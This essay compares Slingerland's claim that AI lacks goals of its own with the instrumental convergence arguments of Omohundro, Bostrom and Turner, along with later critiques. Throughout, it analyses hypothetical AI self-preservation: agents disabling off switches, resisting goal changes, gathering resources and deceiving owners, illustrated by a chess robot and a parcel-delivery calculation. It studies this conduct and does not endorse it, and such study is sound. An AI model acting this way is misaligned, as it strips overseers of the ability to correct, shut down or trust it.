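# Edward Slingerland's argument that AI lacks goals of its own, and the Omohundro and Bostrom arguments about AI drives

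## What Slingerland argued in 2015

In January 2015 Edward Slingerland, a scholar of early Chinese thought, published a short essay arguing that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are tools with no goals of their own and are therefore no threat in themselves. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 had already taken nearly the opposite view, arguing that a machine with almost any goal could gain reasons to protect itself and gather resources, even if nobody wanted it to. Slingerland mentions neither of them, so the dispute described here is a reconstruction. It has since become a practical dispute because companies now train AI systems to pursue objectives over many steps with little supervision.

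Slingerland came to the subject from outside AI research. According to *About Edward Slingerland*, the biography on his website, he is a professor of philosophy at the University of British Columbia who works on early Chinese thought and the cognitive science of religion. From 2005 to 2015 he held a research chair in Chinese thought and embodied cognition. Embodied cognition is roughly the view that thinking depends on having a body. The essay reflects this interest in the body by treating wanting as something living bodies do.

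He wrote it for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of 186 short replies. Edge is the website of the literary agent John Brockman, who each January put one question to a large group of scientists and writers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, and Brockman mentioned it in his prompt, along with Stephen Hawking's recent warning that full AI could end the human race. Brockman also asked what the machines might be thinking about, whether they would expect civil rights, whether they have feelings, and what kind of government they would choose for us. Bostrom and Omohundro both sent in replies.

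Slingerland does not seem to have returned to the subject. His website's list of *Journal Articles & Book Chapters* includes a 2018 study that used machine learning to compare early Chinese texts, but nothing on the goals or risks of AI. We therefore have to rely on the 2015 essay for his position, and can only guess what he thinks of later systems.

### The argument, premise by premise

Asked what he thinks about machines that think, Slingerland begins his reply on Edge with "Not much". He makes one exception, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is that such machines are useful as proof that thought needs no mystical extra ingredient of the kind that people who separate mind from body still believe in. His complaint is about the machines' motives, not that they lack a soul or that silicon can't think.

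Put as numbered premises, with one that he leaves unstated, the argument runs like this:

1. People picture a thinking machine by analogy with themselves, as a mind like ours but much smarter and faster.
2. The analogy is a bad one. An AI system is a tool and not an organism, and a really powerful, versatile screwdriver would be a better picture of it.
3. Tools want nothing. People want a disease diagnosed or a living room vacuumed, and they build those "wants" into the machine.
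4. Thinking is about something only because goals drive it, so a machine without goals is not thinking about anything.
5. Motivational direction comes from natural selection working on organisms. Selection gave humans instincts, emotions and drives that helped them to pass on their genes, and these include desires to win, to dominate and to control.
6. Natural selection has not worked on AI systems. (This is the unstated one.)
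7. So even an AI that matched human intelligence would lack direction, which would have to come from outside.
8. So the only thing to fear is the people who make and use such systems.

The claim about analogy (1) explains how sensible people come to have a fear that Slingerland finds baffling, but it doesn't by itself show that the fear is mistaken. If AI systems did turn out to have drives like ours, picturing them as fast, clever people would be a good way to think about them. Similarly, the screwdriver comparison is a vivid way to say that AI systems want nothing, but a reader who suspects that they do want things, unlike screwdrivers, has no reason yet to give up that suspicion.

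Slingerland's argument depends on natural selection (5 and 6). He argues that people are ambitious because ancestors who wanted to win left more descendants. Without that history, there is no reason to expect ambition, however intelligent a system is. Its intelligence could be *directionless intelligence*, a capacity to solve problems that contains no goals. It is natural to conclude that intelligence brings ambition, because the only highly intelligent creatures people have met are other people, who have both.

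Slingerland assumes, without saying so, that nothing resembling selection has shaped AI systems. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in another reply on Edge, agrees that human motives evolved but reaches the opposite conclusion. She argues that phones, servers and computers are evolving too, as people add new ones piecemeal and link them together, and that designers who expect to choose the motivations of thinking machines are deluding themselves. Her use of "evolution" is rather loose, but her point still casts doubt on Slingerland's assumption, which he doesn't argue for. Perhaps he didn't need to for the programs of 2015 that he had in mind, since he describes people as writing their instructions.

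The claim about thinking (4) is somewhat peripheral, since the conclusion about danger doesn't depend on it. Philosophers call the fact that a thought is about something, such as lunch or Paris, its "intentionality". Slingerland holds that this "aboutness" derives from goals, so he turns down Brockman's invitation, arguing that asking what a machine might be thinking about is a category mistake, like asking what a number weighs. But this inference assumes that machines have no goals, so it can't also be evidence for that. If a machine did have goals, then by this standard its thinking might be about something.

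### Final, instrumental and supplied goals

The word "goal" has several meanings in this debate. Suppose a man goes on holiday and asks his neighbour to keep his tomatoes alive. The neighbour now has a *supplied goal*, an objective that somebody else gave her. To achieve it, she needs the key to the garden gate and a working hose. Those are *instrumental goals*, things she pursues because they help with something else. She might be doing all this to stay on good terms with the people next door. If she wants that for its own sake, it is her *final goal*.

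"Supplied" describes where a goal came from, while "final" and "instrumental" describe its role. For the neighbour, the tomatoes are a supplied goal and also an instrumental one, because she waters them for the sake of the friendship. If the job goes to a machine that can plan but has no friendships to keep up, the tomatoes are still a supplied goal, since the man chose them, but they are now a final goal because the machine has no further goal that they serve.

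In the example, the man gave his neighbour one goal and never mentioned the key. When she looked at the gate, she saw that she needed the key to achieve his goal, so getting it became a second goal. She didn't inherit a desire for that particular key from her ancestors either. Slingerland traces the goals of organisms to natural selection, and whatever direction a machine has to people. He doesn't discuss goals that arise as means to other goals.

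### Four claims that run together

We can use these terms to separate four claims that Slingerland makes within a few lines of one another. A reader who accepts one of them can easily come away believing all four.

**AI has no human instincts.** This claim rests on the premises about natural selection and is the best supported of his claims. Chess programs did not evolve from ancestors that left more offspring by winning fights. Slingerland adds that AI systems have no emotions, including empathy and resentment. Someone could accept all of this and still think that an AI system has goals unlike those of a primate.

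The claim that **AI has no goals of its own** rests mostly on the premise that people build the "wants" in (3). It is about where goals come from, so it would still be true of a machine that had many goals and pursued them persistently, as long as people had put them all there. In the tomato case, it means that the man, not the machine, chose the tomatoes. It doesn't predict what the machine will do about the gate.

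**AI has no goals at all.** This claim is much stronger than the claim that AI's goals come from people, and Slingerland seems to make it, or nearly. He writes that AI systems, "in and of themselves", are "entirely devoid of intentions or goals". Whether he means the stronger claim depends on why he puts "wants" in quotation marks. If a built-in want is a real goal that comes from a person, then AI systems do have goals, and "in and of themselves" only repeats the claim about origins. To make the stronger claim, he has to mean that a built-in want isn't a goal in any serious sense. He supports this by saying that machines just manipulate 0s and 1s as their programmers intended.

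Whether Slingerland's argument succeeds depends on what counts as a goal. His attention to emotion suggests that he means something a creature feels, and a robot vacuum cleaner has no goals in that sense. Omohundro and Bostrom need only a weaker sense, in which a goal is an outcome that a system's choices reliably bring about, and that it will reach by another route if the first is blocked. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way around a chair has a simple goal of this kind. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the word "goal", and settling that part in Slingerland's favor wouldn't make anyone safer, because what a machine does doesn't depend on whether it feels anything.

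**AI is not dangerous in itself.** This claim rests on all of the above and on another unstated premise, that a machine threatens people only if it wants something. Without qualification, that premise is false, because a machine can attack people without wanting to harm them. The anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson, also writing for Edge, mentions drones that choose their own targets on arrival and tend to attack wedding parties, because a crowd enjoying itself comes to look sinister.

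Slingerland answers this with his second comparison: AI, he says, is no more threatening in itself than a nuclear bomb. Unlike the harmless screwdriver, the bomb is about the most destructive object people have ever made, and he chose it deliberately. He argues that a bomb does nothing on its own, so the people to worry about are those who build it and set it off. On this view, whoever sent the drone caused the wedding guests' deaths.

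Slingerland still sees a danger in people having access to powerful AI, which would join superhuman intelligence and speed to the human motivational system. He calls that combination "scary as hell" and ranks it with smart primates having nuclear weapons, though he notes that we have managed to survive in such a world so far. His claim is the fairly narrow one that the threat could not begin with the machine.

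### Two concessions, and the argument at its strongest

Slingerland concedes two points that a more cautious sceptic might not have: that machines may some day replicate human intelligence, and that there seems to be no reason in principle why they couldn't. He therefore can't dismiss the worry in the most common way, by saying that computers will never be clever enough. His position is also more durable than most scepticism from that time, because it allows for new feats by AI systems and so isn't refuted by them.

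Slingerland also concedes that direction can come from outside. He presents this as part of the reassurance, but people nearly always give the AI systems they build something to do. His description of AI as directionless intelligence therefore applies only to a machine that hasn't yet been put to work. For machines that already have a direction, his only reassurance is that people chose it.

The argument is stronger without the screwdriver comparison and the claim that AI has no goals at all. Every goal has a source, and we know of two: natural selection, which gives goals to organisms, and people, who give goals to machines. Intelligence isn't a third source, because being good at solving problems doesn't determine which problems to solve. Making a pocket calculator a million times faster wouldn't give it a goal. So anyone who predicts that an AI system will try to take over the world needs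 to explain where that goal came from. It can't have come from natural selection. If it came from people, then, as Slingerland says, we should fear those people.

In this form the argument doesn't depend on machines staying stupid or on brains being special. Bostrom accepts a good part of it. His orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, also implies that a clever machine need not end up with the goals people have.

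The step that limits goals to two sources is open to question. The neighbour's wish for the gate key came from neither, at least not directly. The neighbour needed the key to get through the gate to the tomatoes. Slingerland asks why an AI system would want to take over the world, and adds, "What would it do with it?" He thinks the question has no answer because he is looking for something in the machine that would enjoy having the world, as a primate might. But control over the world could be useful even to a machine that enjoys nothing, if it helped with whatever job people had given it.

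## How Omohundro and Bostrom get self-preservation from an ordinary goal

Seven years before Slingerland asked his question, Omohundro (2008) had in effect answered that an AI system with the world at its disposal would do more of whatever it was already doing. In *The basic AI drives*, he argued against the natural assumption that an AI system with a harmless goal will be harmless.

Omohundro's argument starts from a system that seeks some goal, no matter which. Such a system has a reason to model how it works and improve itself, because a better version would get further with the goal. A system that improves itself also has a reason to be clear about its goal. Omohundro therefore expects it to turn the goal into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and to choose roughly like the rational buyers and sellers in economics textbooks. It then has a reason to protect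 the utility function from anyone who might alter it, and to protect its measure of success from corruption. It also has reasons to keep itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) applies similar reasoning to a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop its roboticist from unplugging it, which is the safeguard roboticists like to offer nervous visitors. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it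 play checkers as well, since that would leave less time for chess. It could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, and Omohundro thinks this would lead it to rob banks.

Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives the robot a reason to preserve itself, even if nobody programmed it to do so. *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a collection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, excerpts his reply to the 2015 Edge question. He wrote there that most systems will meet their goals better if they stop people from turning them off, copy themselves, and gain money and computing power. In the same collection, by contrast, the security expert Bruce Schneier thought that threatening a machine with execution would have no effect unless somebody had deliberately programmed it to preserve itself.

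### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) keeps Omohundro's underlying idea and adds a separate claim about which goals a machine could have. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not include choosing worthwhile goals.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A highly intelligent machine could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy.

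It also doesn't imply that a clever machine would be bad at ethics. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that a superintelligent system might write excellent ethics papers and still have no motive to do what they recommend. Slingerland could accept nearly all of this. Bostrom says that an AI system's motives could be far less human than a space alien's, because the alien would have evolved.

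They disagree about the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom claims that attaining certain "instrumental values", things worth having as means, "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that this is true "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources.

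Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. If the agent still exists later, it can act then to make the goal more likely to be achieved. This gives it a reason now to preserve itself, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. Bostrom qualifies most of the five instrumental goals he discusses. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular body. Better thinking isn't always worth the resources it takes, either. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

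Bostrom was uneasy about the word "drive" because it suggests a mental urge that people sometimes resist through willpower. He compares these instrumental goals to filling in a tax return. People do it because failing to would get in the way of much else they want, and nobody would call that a drive. According to *Instrumental succession*, other critics objected to Omohundro's use of "want" and "try" for similar reasons. Slingerland's point that machines lack evolved urges therefore doesn't rebut Bostrom, who doesn't claim they have any.

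### Ten days of parcels

The reasoning applies even to agents that aren't superintelligent. Suppose a delivery agent scores one point per parcel. It can deliver 10 a day, the job lasts 10 days, and there is a 40% chance that the owner will switch it off after day 5. If it only delivers parcels, it scores 50 points in the first five days and has a 60% chance of another 50, for an expected total of 80. If it instead spends one early day disabling the off switch, it loses that day's 10 points but is certain to score the other 90.

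| Situation | Deliver every day | Spend one early day on something else |
|---|---|---|
| 40% risk of a switch-off after day 5 | 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80 | 9 × 10 = 90 |
| The job ends on day 5 anyway | 5 × 10 = 50 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| 40% risk, with a penalty of 15 for interfering | 80 | 90 − 15 = 75 |
| No risk, and the day goes on getting a second van | 10 × 10 = 100 | 9 × 20 = 180 |

In the terms of the previous section, delivering parcels is the supplied goal and disabling the switch is an instrumental goal. Survival adds nothing to the score except through the parcels the agent could still deliver, so disabling the switch wastes a day if the job ends on day 5. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes this line and adds that survival is then useful only for as long as it takes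 to fetch the coffee. The worry is mostly about goals that extend much further into the future.

The agent would also do better to leave the switch alone if the chance of a switch-off were below 20%. A penalty above 10 for tampering also removes the incentive, and is a simple case of what Omohundro means by counteracting a drive. But the agent has to expect to receive the penalty. If the owner would notice the tampering only half the time, a penalty of 15 averages 7.5, which is too small to remove the incentive.

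The same calculation applies to a change of goal. Suppose the owner has no plans to switch the machine off, but there is the same 40% chance that the owner will change its goal to collecting litter after day 5. The machine would keep running, but its parcel score would be the same as if it were off. An agent that judges its plans by that score therefore has the same reason to spend a day preventing the change.

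Getting the van takes a day but doubles the machine's rate of work, so it saves time on any job that would otherwise take more than two days, whether or not anyone is thinking of switching the machine off. Keeping the job short is therefore better protection against an agent that resists shutdown than against one that acquires things. Getting the van may be harmless, depending on who owns it.

### What the theses leave open

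An agent with no score has no basis for comparing its options, so however well it plans, it has no reason to disable the switch, get a van or deliver a parcel. Both theses describe what happens once an agent has a goal. Neither says that intelligence creates goals, so both are consistent with Slingerland's idea of directionless intelligence.

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments also don't show that every AI system has a goal. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper he later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks why an intelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. He considers this a fair question for Bostrom, but grants for the sake of argument that the system has desires.

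Bostrom says that a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would turn on people if it expected more digits from destroying them than from cooperating. But he doesn't claim that every goal makes taking over the world worthwhile. He says that gathering resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it, and that rivals of similar power complicate the argument in ways that nobody fully understands.

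Choosing a modest goal may not avoid the problem. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a small chance that it has miscounted or that one of them doesn't meet the specification, so it checks. Each further check is less useful than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action would score better, it will keep checking and acquiring resources to check with.

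Even a tiny penalty for acquiring resources would eventually stop the paperclip agent, but without one it loses nothing by continuing. In Gallow's example, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has such a penalty built in, because hoarding resources delays the milk. How modest a goal sounds is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do to achieve it.

### What the theorems prove

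Because people disagree about whether these arguments are obvious or preposterous, a few researchers have tried to replace them with proofs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe of separate regions, some of which make no difference to an agent's score. The agent can use resources from one region to act in another. Having more resources never removes an option, so gathering them from a region the agent is indifferent to can't lower its score, provided that doing so doesn't leave it with fewer resources in the end. Gathering them raises the score whenever the best plan elsewhere needs those resources. According to the model, a powerful agent would leave people alone only if its score depended on the state of the region where they live, and perhaps not even then. It would trade with them only while it gained more by trade than by force.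 Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems aren't difficult. Much depends on the assumption that the agent can gather resources without using up many of its own.

The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a simplified version before criticising it. An agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which has a reward, and later rewards count for less according to a discount rate, γ. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns the highest possible total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

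$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *V\** is the most reward that an agent with reward function *R* could get starting from *s*, and 𝔼 averages over the reward functions that the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for being in *s*, because power concerns the future. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In words, a state is powerful if it is a good place to start from, on average, across the goals the agent might have.

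Turner and colleagues then proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer under most reward functions, and that moving towards the larger set of options tends to be optimal. They count one state as having more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's with the states relabelled. Shutdown in such a model is usually a state that leads only to itself, so it has very few options.

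They define "most" by taking any reward function, shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how often each move comes out best. Suppose a robot can end up permanently in any one of four places, one of which is "off", and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign them, and "off" gets the highest reward in six. In the other 18, a robot that cares about the long run should stay on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a dissertation that includes proofs of this kind, concludes that the vast majority of objectives favour plans that avoid shutdown.

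The theorems are about agents that act optimally. They don't model training or anything else that would explain why an agent has one reward function rather than another. Turner and colleagues think that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, as in Omohundro's bank robbery example, but they offer this as a conjecture, and the theorems don't prove it.

### From useful to likely

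Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that certain things would help agents reach many different goals with the claim that many agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the argument about shutdown needs strong extra premises to give much support to fears of a catastrophe.

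This is a good objection to the chess robot. The robot robs banks because Omohundro gave it only one goal and no scruples, and he himself says that designers should build in cooperative goals. The objection has less force against the parcel agent, because many agents that wouldn't rob anyone might still tamper with a switch.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a difficulty at an earlier step of Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Promoting a goal about parcels means increasing a number, but it's much less clear what would promote a goal such as being a good assistant.

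Thorstad also objects to how Turner's theorems count states. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that is true, there is an easy fix for the danger. But perhaps a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is just another way of being off. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument relied on that number.

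Thorstad also doubts that shuffling rewards shows how real agents are likely to turn out. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. More shuffles of that person's values would rank a crime first than would rank helping first, and adding more crimes to the list widens the gap. This doesn't make the person any more likely to be a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning don't assign values at random. Thorstad expects reasonably good training to do something similar for a capable AI system. The analogy shows that counting shuffles isn't enough to predict how an agent will turn out, but experiments would have to show whether training works that well.

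Gallow grants that an AI's desires are drawn at random and still gets a weaker result than Bostrom's. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assigns a random value to every way the world could turn out, independently of the others. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them keeps her alive, because for every set of desires that favours living there is an opposite set that favours dying. Gallow does find that she would lean towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or give her more choices later, but he finds no such bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement.

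The bias towards more choices is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow doesn't think it amounts to a bias towards power. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce Sia's options, because Sia would have fewer agents to interact with.

Sia is an unusual agent because its desires are random, and random desires almost never have the kind of pattern that an ordinary goal has. Someone who wants parcels delivered, for example, will usually prefer a world with 91 deliveries to an otherwise similar world with 90. People also give machines goals to get jobs done, rather than at random, and many of those jobs take a long time. Gallow accepts that an agent may be more likely to want the task that people train it for than an arbitrary one, but sets this aside. His result is therefore a good reason not to predict self-preservation from intelligence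 alone, but it doesn't affect the parcel calculation, which starts from a known goal.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal will fail to achieve it, but by then it is no longer the agent's goal. They argue that the agent therefore never fails to do what instrumental rationality requires.

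In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still has the goal and is passing up something she needs to achieve it. The paper's answer is that means-rationality doesn't forbid setting oneself up to fail at a goal one will no longer have.

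Both sides seem to be right about different agents. A parcel agent that judges all ten days by its present score will count a move to litter collection as a loss, and so has a reason to prevent it. An agent that judges each day by the goal it will have that day loses nothing. Having a goal doesn't determine which kind of agent it is. The paper's co-author agreed in the discussion that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which looks for convergent goals in a language model during reinforcement learning, concludes that Gallow's critique and the timing problem don't remove the safety concern but do change what the evidence needs to show. The timing problem doesn't affect the argument about resources, because an agent that doesn't mind switching to litter collection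 after day 5 would still gain from getting a second van on day 1.

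## Whether goals supplied by people are enough

Slingerland and Bostrom both think that a system could be highly intelligent without having any particular motive, and neither expects a machine to come to resent its makers or enjoy ruling them. Many of Bostrom's early critics missed that this was his view. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) argues that the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher John Searle were both answering a Hollywood story, in which AI becomes more human as it becomes cleverer, develops pride or greed, and rebels. In Bostrom's story, the machine only gets better at planning, and it treats people as resources or competition because its plans work better that way. Slingerland's argument is a good answer to the Hollywood story but does little to rebut Bostrom's.

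Slingerland thinks a machine is still a tool after somebody gives it a goal, whereas Bostrom thinks a goal from outside can give rise to AI drives just as any other goal can.

### Does the goal have to be the machine's own?

Slingerland claims that thinking is about something only because goals drive it. Searle makes a related, better-known distinction between original intentionality, which a thought has by itself, and derived intentionality, which a thing has because people use it to mean something. Your thought about eggs is about eggs however anyone else interprets it, while the word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs only because of the people who write and read it. In Searle's view, computers, like the list, have only derived intentionality.

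Searle applied this to AI risk in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which MIRI quotes. He argues that machines have, literally speaking, "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so they can't set out to destroy anyone. To be malicious, a machine would need a real motive, and Searle thinks only a conscious being can have one. His grounds differ from Slingerland's, which are about evolution, but he also accepts that people could use machines to do harm, since somebody could easily program robots to kill every human they recognise.

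Bostrom had already written in a footnote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" is irrelevant to his concerns. He thinks one could, but his book doesn't assume it. Searle's own example helps to show why the question doesn't matter here. He denies that Deep Blue literally played chess against Garry Kasparov, because the computer wasn't conscious of anything, but Kasparov still lost. If you were trapped on a giant chessboard while Deep Blue steered a robotic knight towards you, as MIRI imagines, you wouldn't much care whether Deep Blue met the definition of a chess player.

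Searle nearly grants this. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as asking who cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess. He makes an exception only for malice, but Bostrom's argument doesn't involve malice, so the exception doesn't rebut it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Slingerland mentions with approval, offers a much less demanding account of goals. His "intentional stance" predicts what a system will do by assuming that it has goals and beliefs and acts sensibly on them. For example, you can play against a chess program far more easily by assuming that it wants your queen than by studying its circuits. If the predictions work, the system has those goals in the sense that Dennett thinks matters.

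Dennett also attacks Searle's distinction by accepting that the intentionality of computers is derived but arguing that ours is too, because natural selection designed us. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, quotes Dennett's claim that a remembered shopping list has no more original intentionality than one on paper. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls suggesting that people are survival machines for their genes, and being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed this as too radical when the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

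Slingerland also says that natural selection gave people their goals because those goals helped to spread genes. If a goal doesn't count as one's own when an outside process put it there, then people have no goals of their own either. He could reply that people feel their goals and machines don't. That is a real difference, but his argument would then depend on feeling, not on where the goals came from.

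Nanay objects that Dennett relies on the disputed biological claim that selection explains why creatures have the traits they have. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that selection only removes creatures. Suppose an animal inherited a useful trait from her mother, in whom the mutation arose, while her uncle lacked the trait and died young. Selection removed the uncle, but his death didn't affect what she inherited. Karen Neander and others reply that selection over many generations does help to explain traits. Sober's objection doesn't help Slingerland much, because he too needs natural selection to explain why people want to win.

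The convergence argument requires a system to have a goal in Dennett's sense and to meet a few further conditions. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, but it will never protect its power cable, because it chooses only among moves on a board. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, call such a program's goal "conditional, myopic, circumscribed, and non-reflective", and add that the program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. To disable its off switch, the parcel agent has to know that the switch exists, be able to reach it, and have a score that depends on parcels delivered after day 5. These further conditions concern the system's knowledge, its abilities and how far ahead its goal extends, so it makes no difference whose goal it is.

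Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that real systems fall short of these requirements. He thinks people use the word "goal" both for the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which come with a coherent self and an impulse to preserve it, and for the very different, narrow targets that people program into computers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has defended talk of AI systems' motivations as "useful and predictive", which is roughly Dennett's position. Boudry replies that the group assumes that each system has goals coherent enough to make it a single agent.

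That is a fair complaint, but Dennett's test can also check it. If what a system pursues in one situation is no guide to what it pursues in the next, crediting it with a lasting goal will produce bad predictions, and Boudry will be right. Experiments could settle this. His other point, that AI deception is only an appearance because the system has no interests at stake, matters less, because an owner who believes a false report that the off switch still works is in the same trouble whether or not the system has interests.

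### Do motives need an evolutionary history?

Like Slingerland, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think ambition comes from natural selection. In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. People link the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank. Female Asian elephants are also highly intelligent, but they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, who compete for mates, often fight. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and that AI systems never needed to evolve a survival instinct.

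The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same point in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019): "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." That is consistent with Bostrom's view. MIRI, answering a similar passage of Pinker's, accepts that intelligence and final goals are independent but denies that this makes instrumental goals independent of each other. A machine that calculates pi and one that makes paperclips have unrelated final goals, but the same electricity may be useful to both.

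In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler makes a more careful case, because he starts from how companies now produce AI systems. He accepts that selection shapes them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, towards whatever does better on the training tasks, and researchers keep the designs and methods that work. But nothing in this process rewards an individual system for continuing to exist. Animals, by contrast, all descend from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else they do. Drexler therefore expects AI systems to show "responsive agency", applying intelligence to a task when somebody asks.

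This premise is better than Slingerland's unstated one, that nothing like selection has acted on AI, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Drexler accepts that systems can behave in goal-directed and even self-preserving ways, for instance because of reinforcement learning, and says only that this depends on how people build them. In January 2026 he revised the essay, renamed it *The Resource Frame*, and wrote in it that arguments for instrumental convergence are "correct given their conditions". The main condition is that a system acts on final goals and doesn't merely reason about them.

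Drexler also describes a way that evolved motives could reach machines, which Slingerland didn't consider. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to stay alive, gain power and carry out long plans. A model can pick up these patterns of motivation and act on them when the context calls for it. Drexler thinks that patterns learned this way are easier to change than an animal's instincts. He may be right, but that is much less reassuring than the claim that a machine has no source for such motives.

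Slingerland's own account of evolution raises a further doubt. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but he writes for Edge that it left people "saddled with all sorts of goals", such as winning. A process that selects for one thing can evidently produce a creature that wants another. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares, who worked on the 2016 theorems about resources, also argues from human evolution that a system that mostly does what people want during training might stop doing so once it became more capable. Training is far more deliberate than evolution, so the analogy is loose, but it does show that "we then build these 'wants' into them" is a claim about engineering that could turn out false.

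Other writers think natural selection is already at work on machines. Blackmore (2015) thinks phones and servers are evolving, driven by information that gets itself copied. She points to programs that write other programs that no human can understand or track. She also doubts that people could insist on being looked after, because they are too eager for what the machines give them. She doesn't say what would count as a generation or how one machine inherits anything from another, so it is hard to derive a prediction from her account.

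The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks gave a stricter version in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which Boudry and Friederich summarise and then criticise. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some survive and reproduce better than others, and their offspring inherit the differences. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some succeed better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so he expects it to produce selfish AI.

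Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from breeding, and this has made many breeds meek and obedient. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore needs blind selection, with nobody choosing the survivors, and the three conditions don't require that. People still decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, but add that a domesticated system need not be safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select the AI systems that are best at killing.

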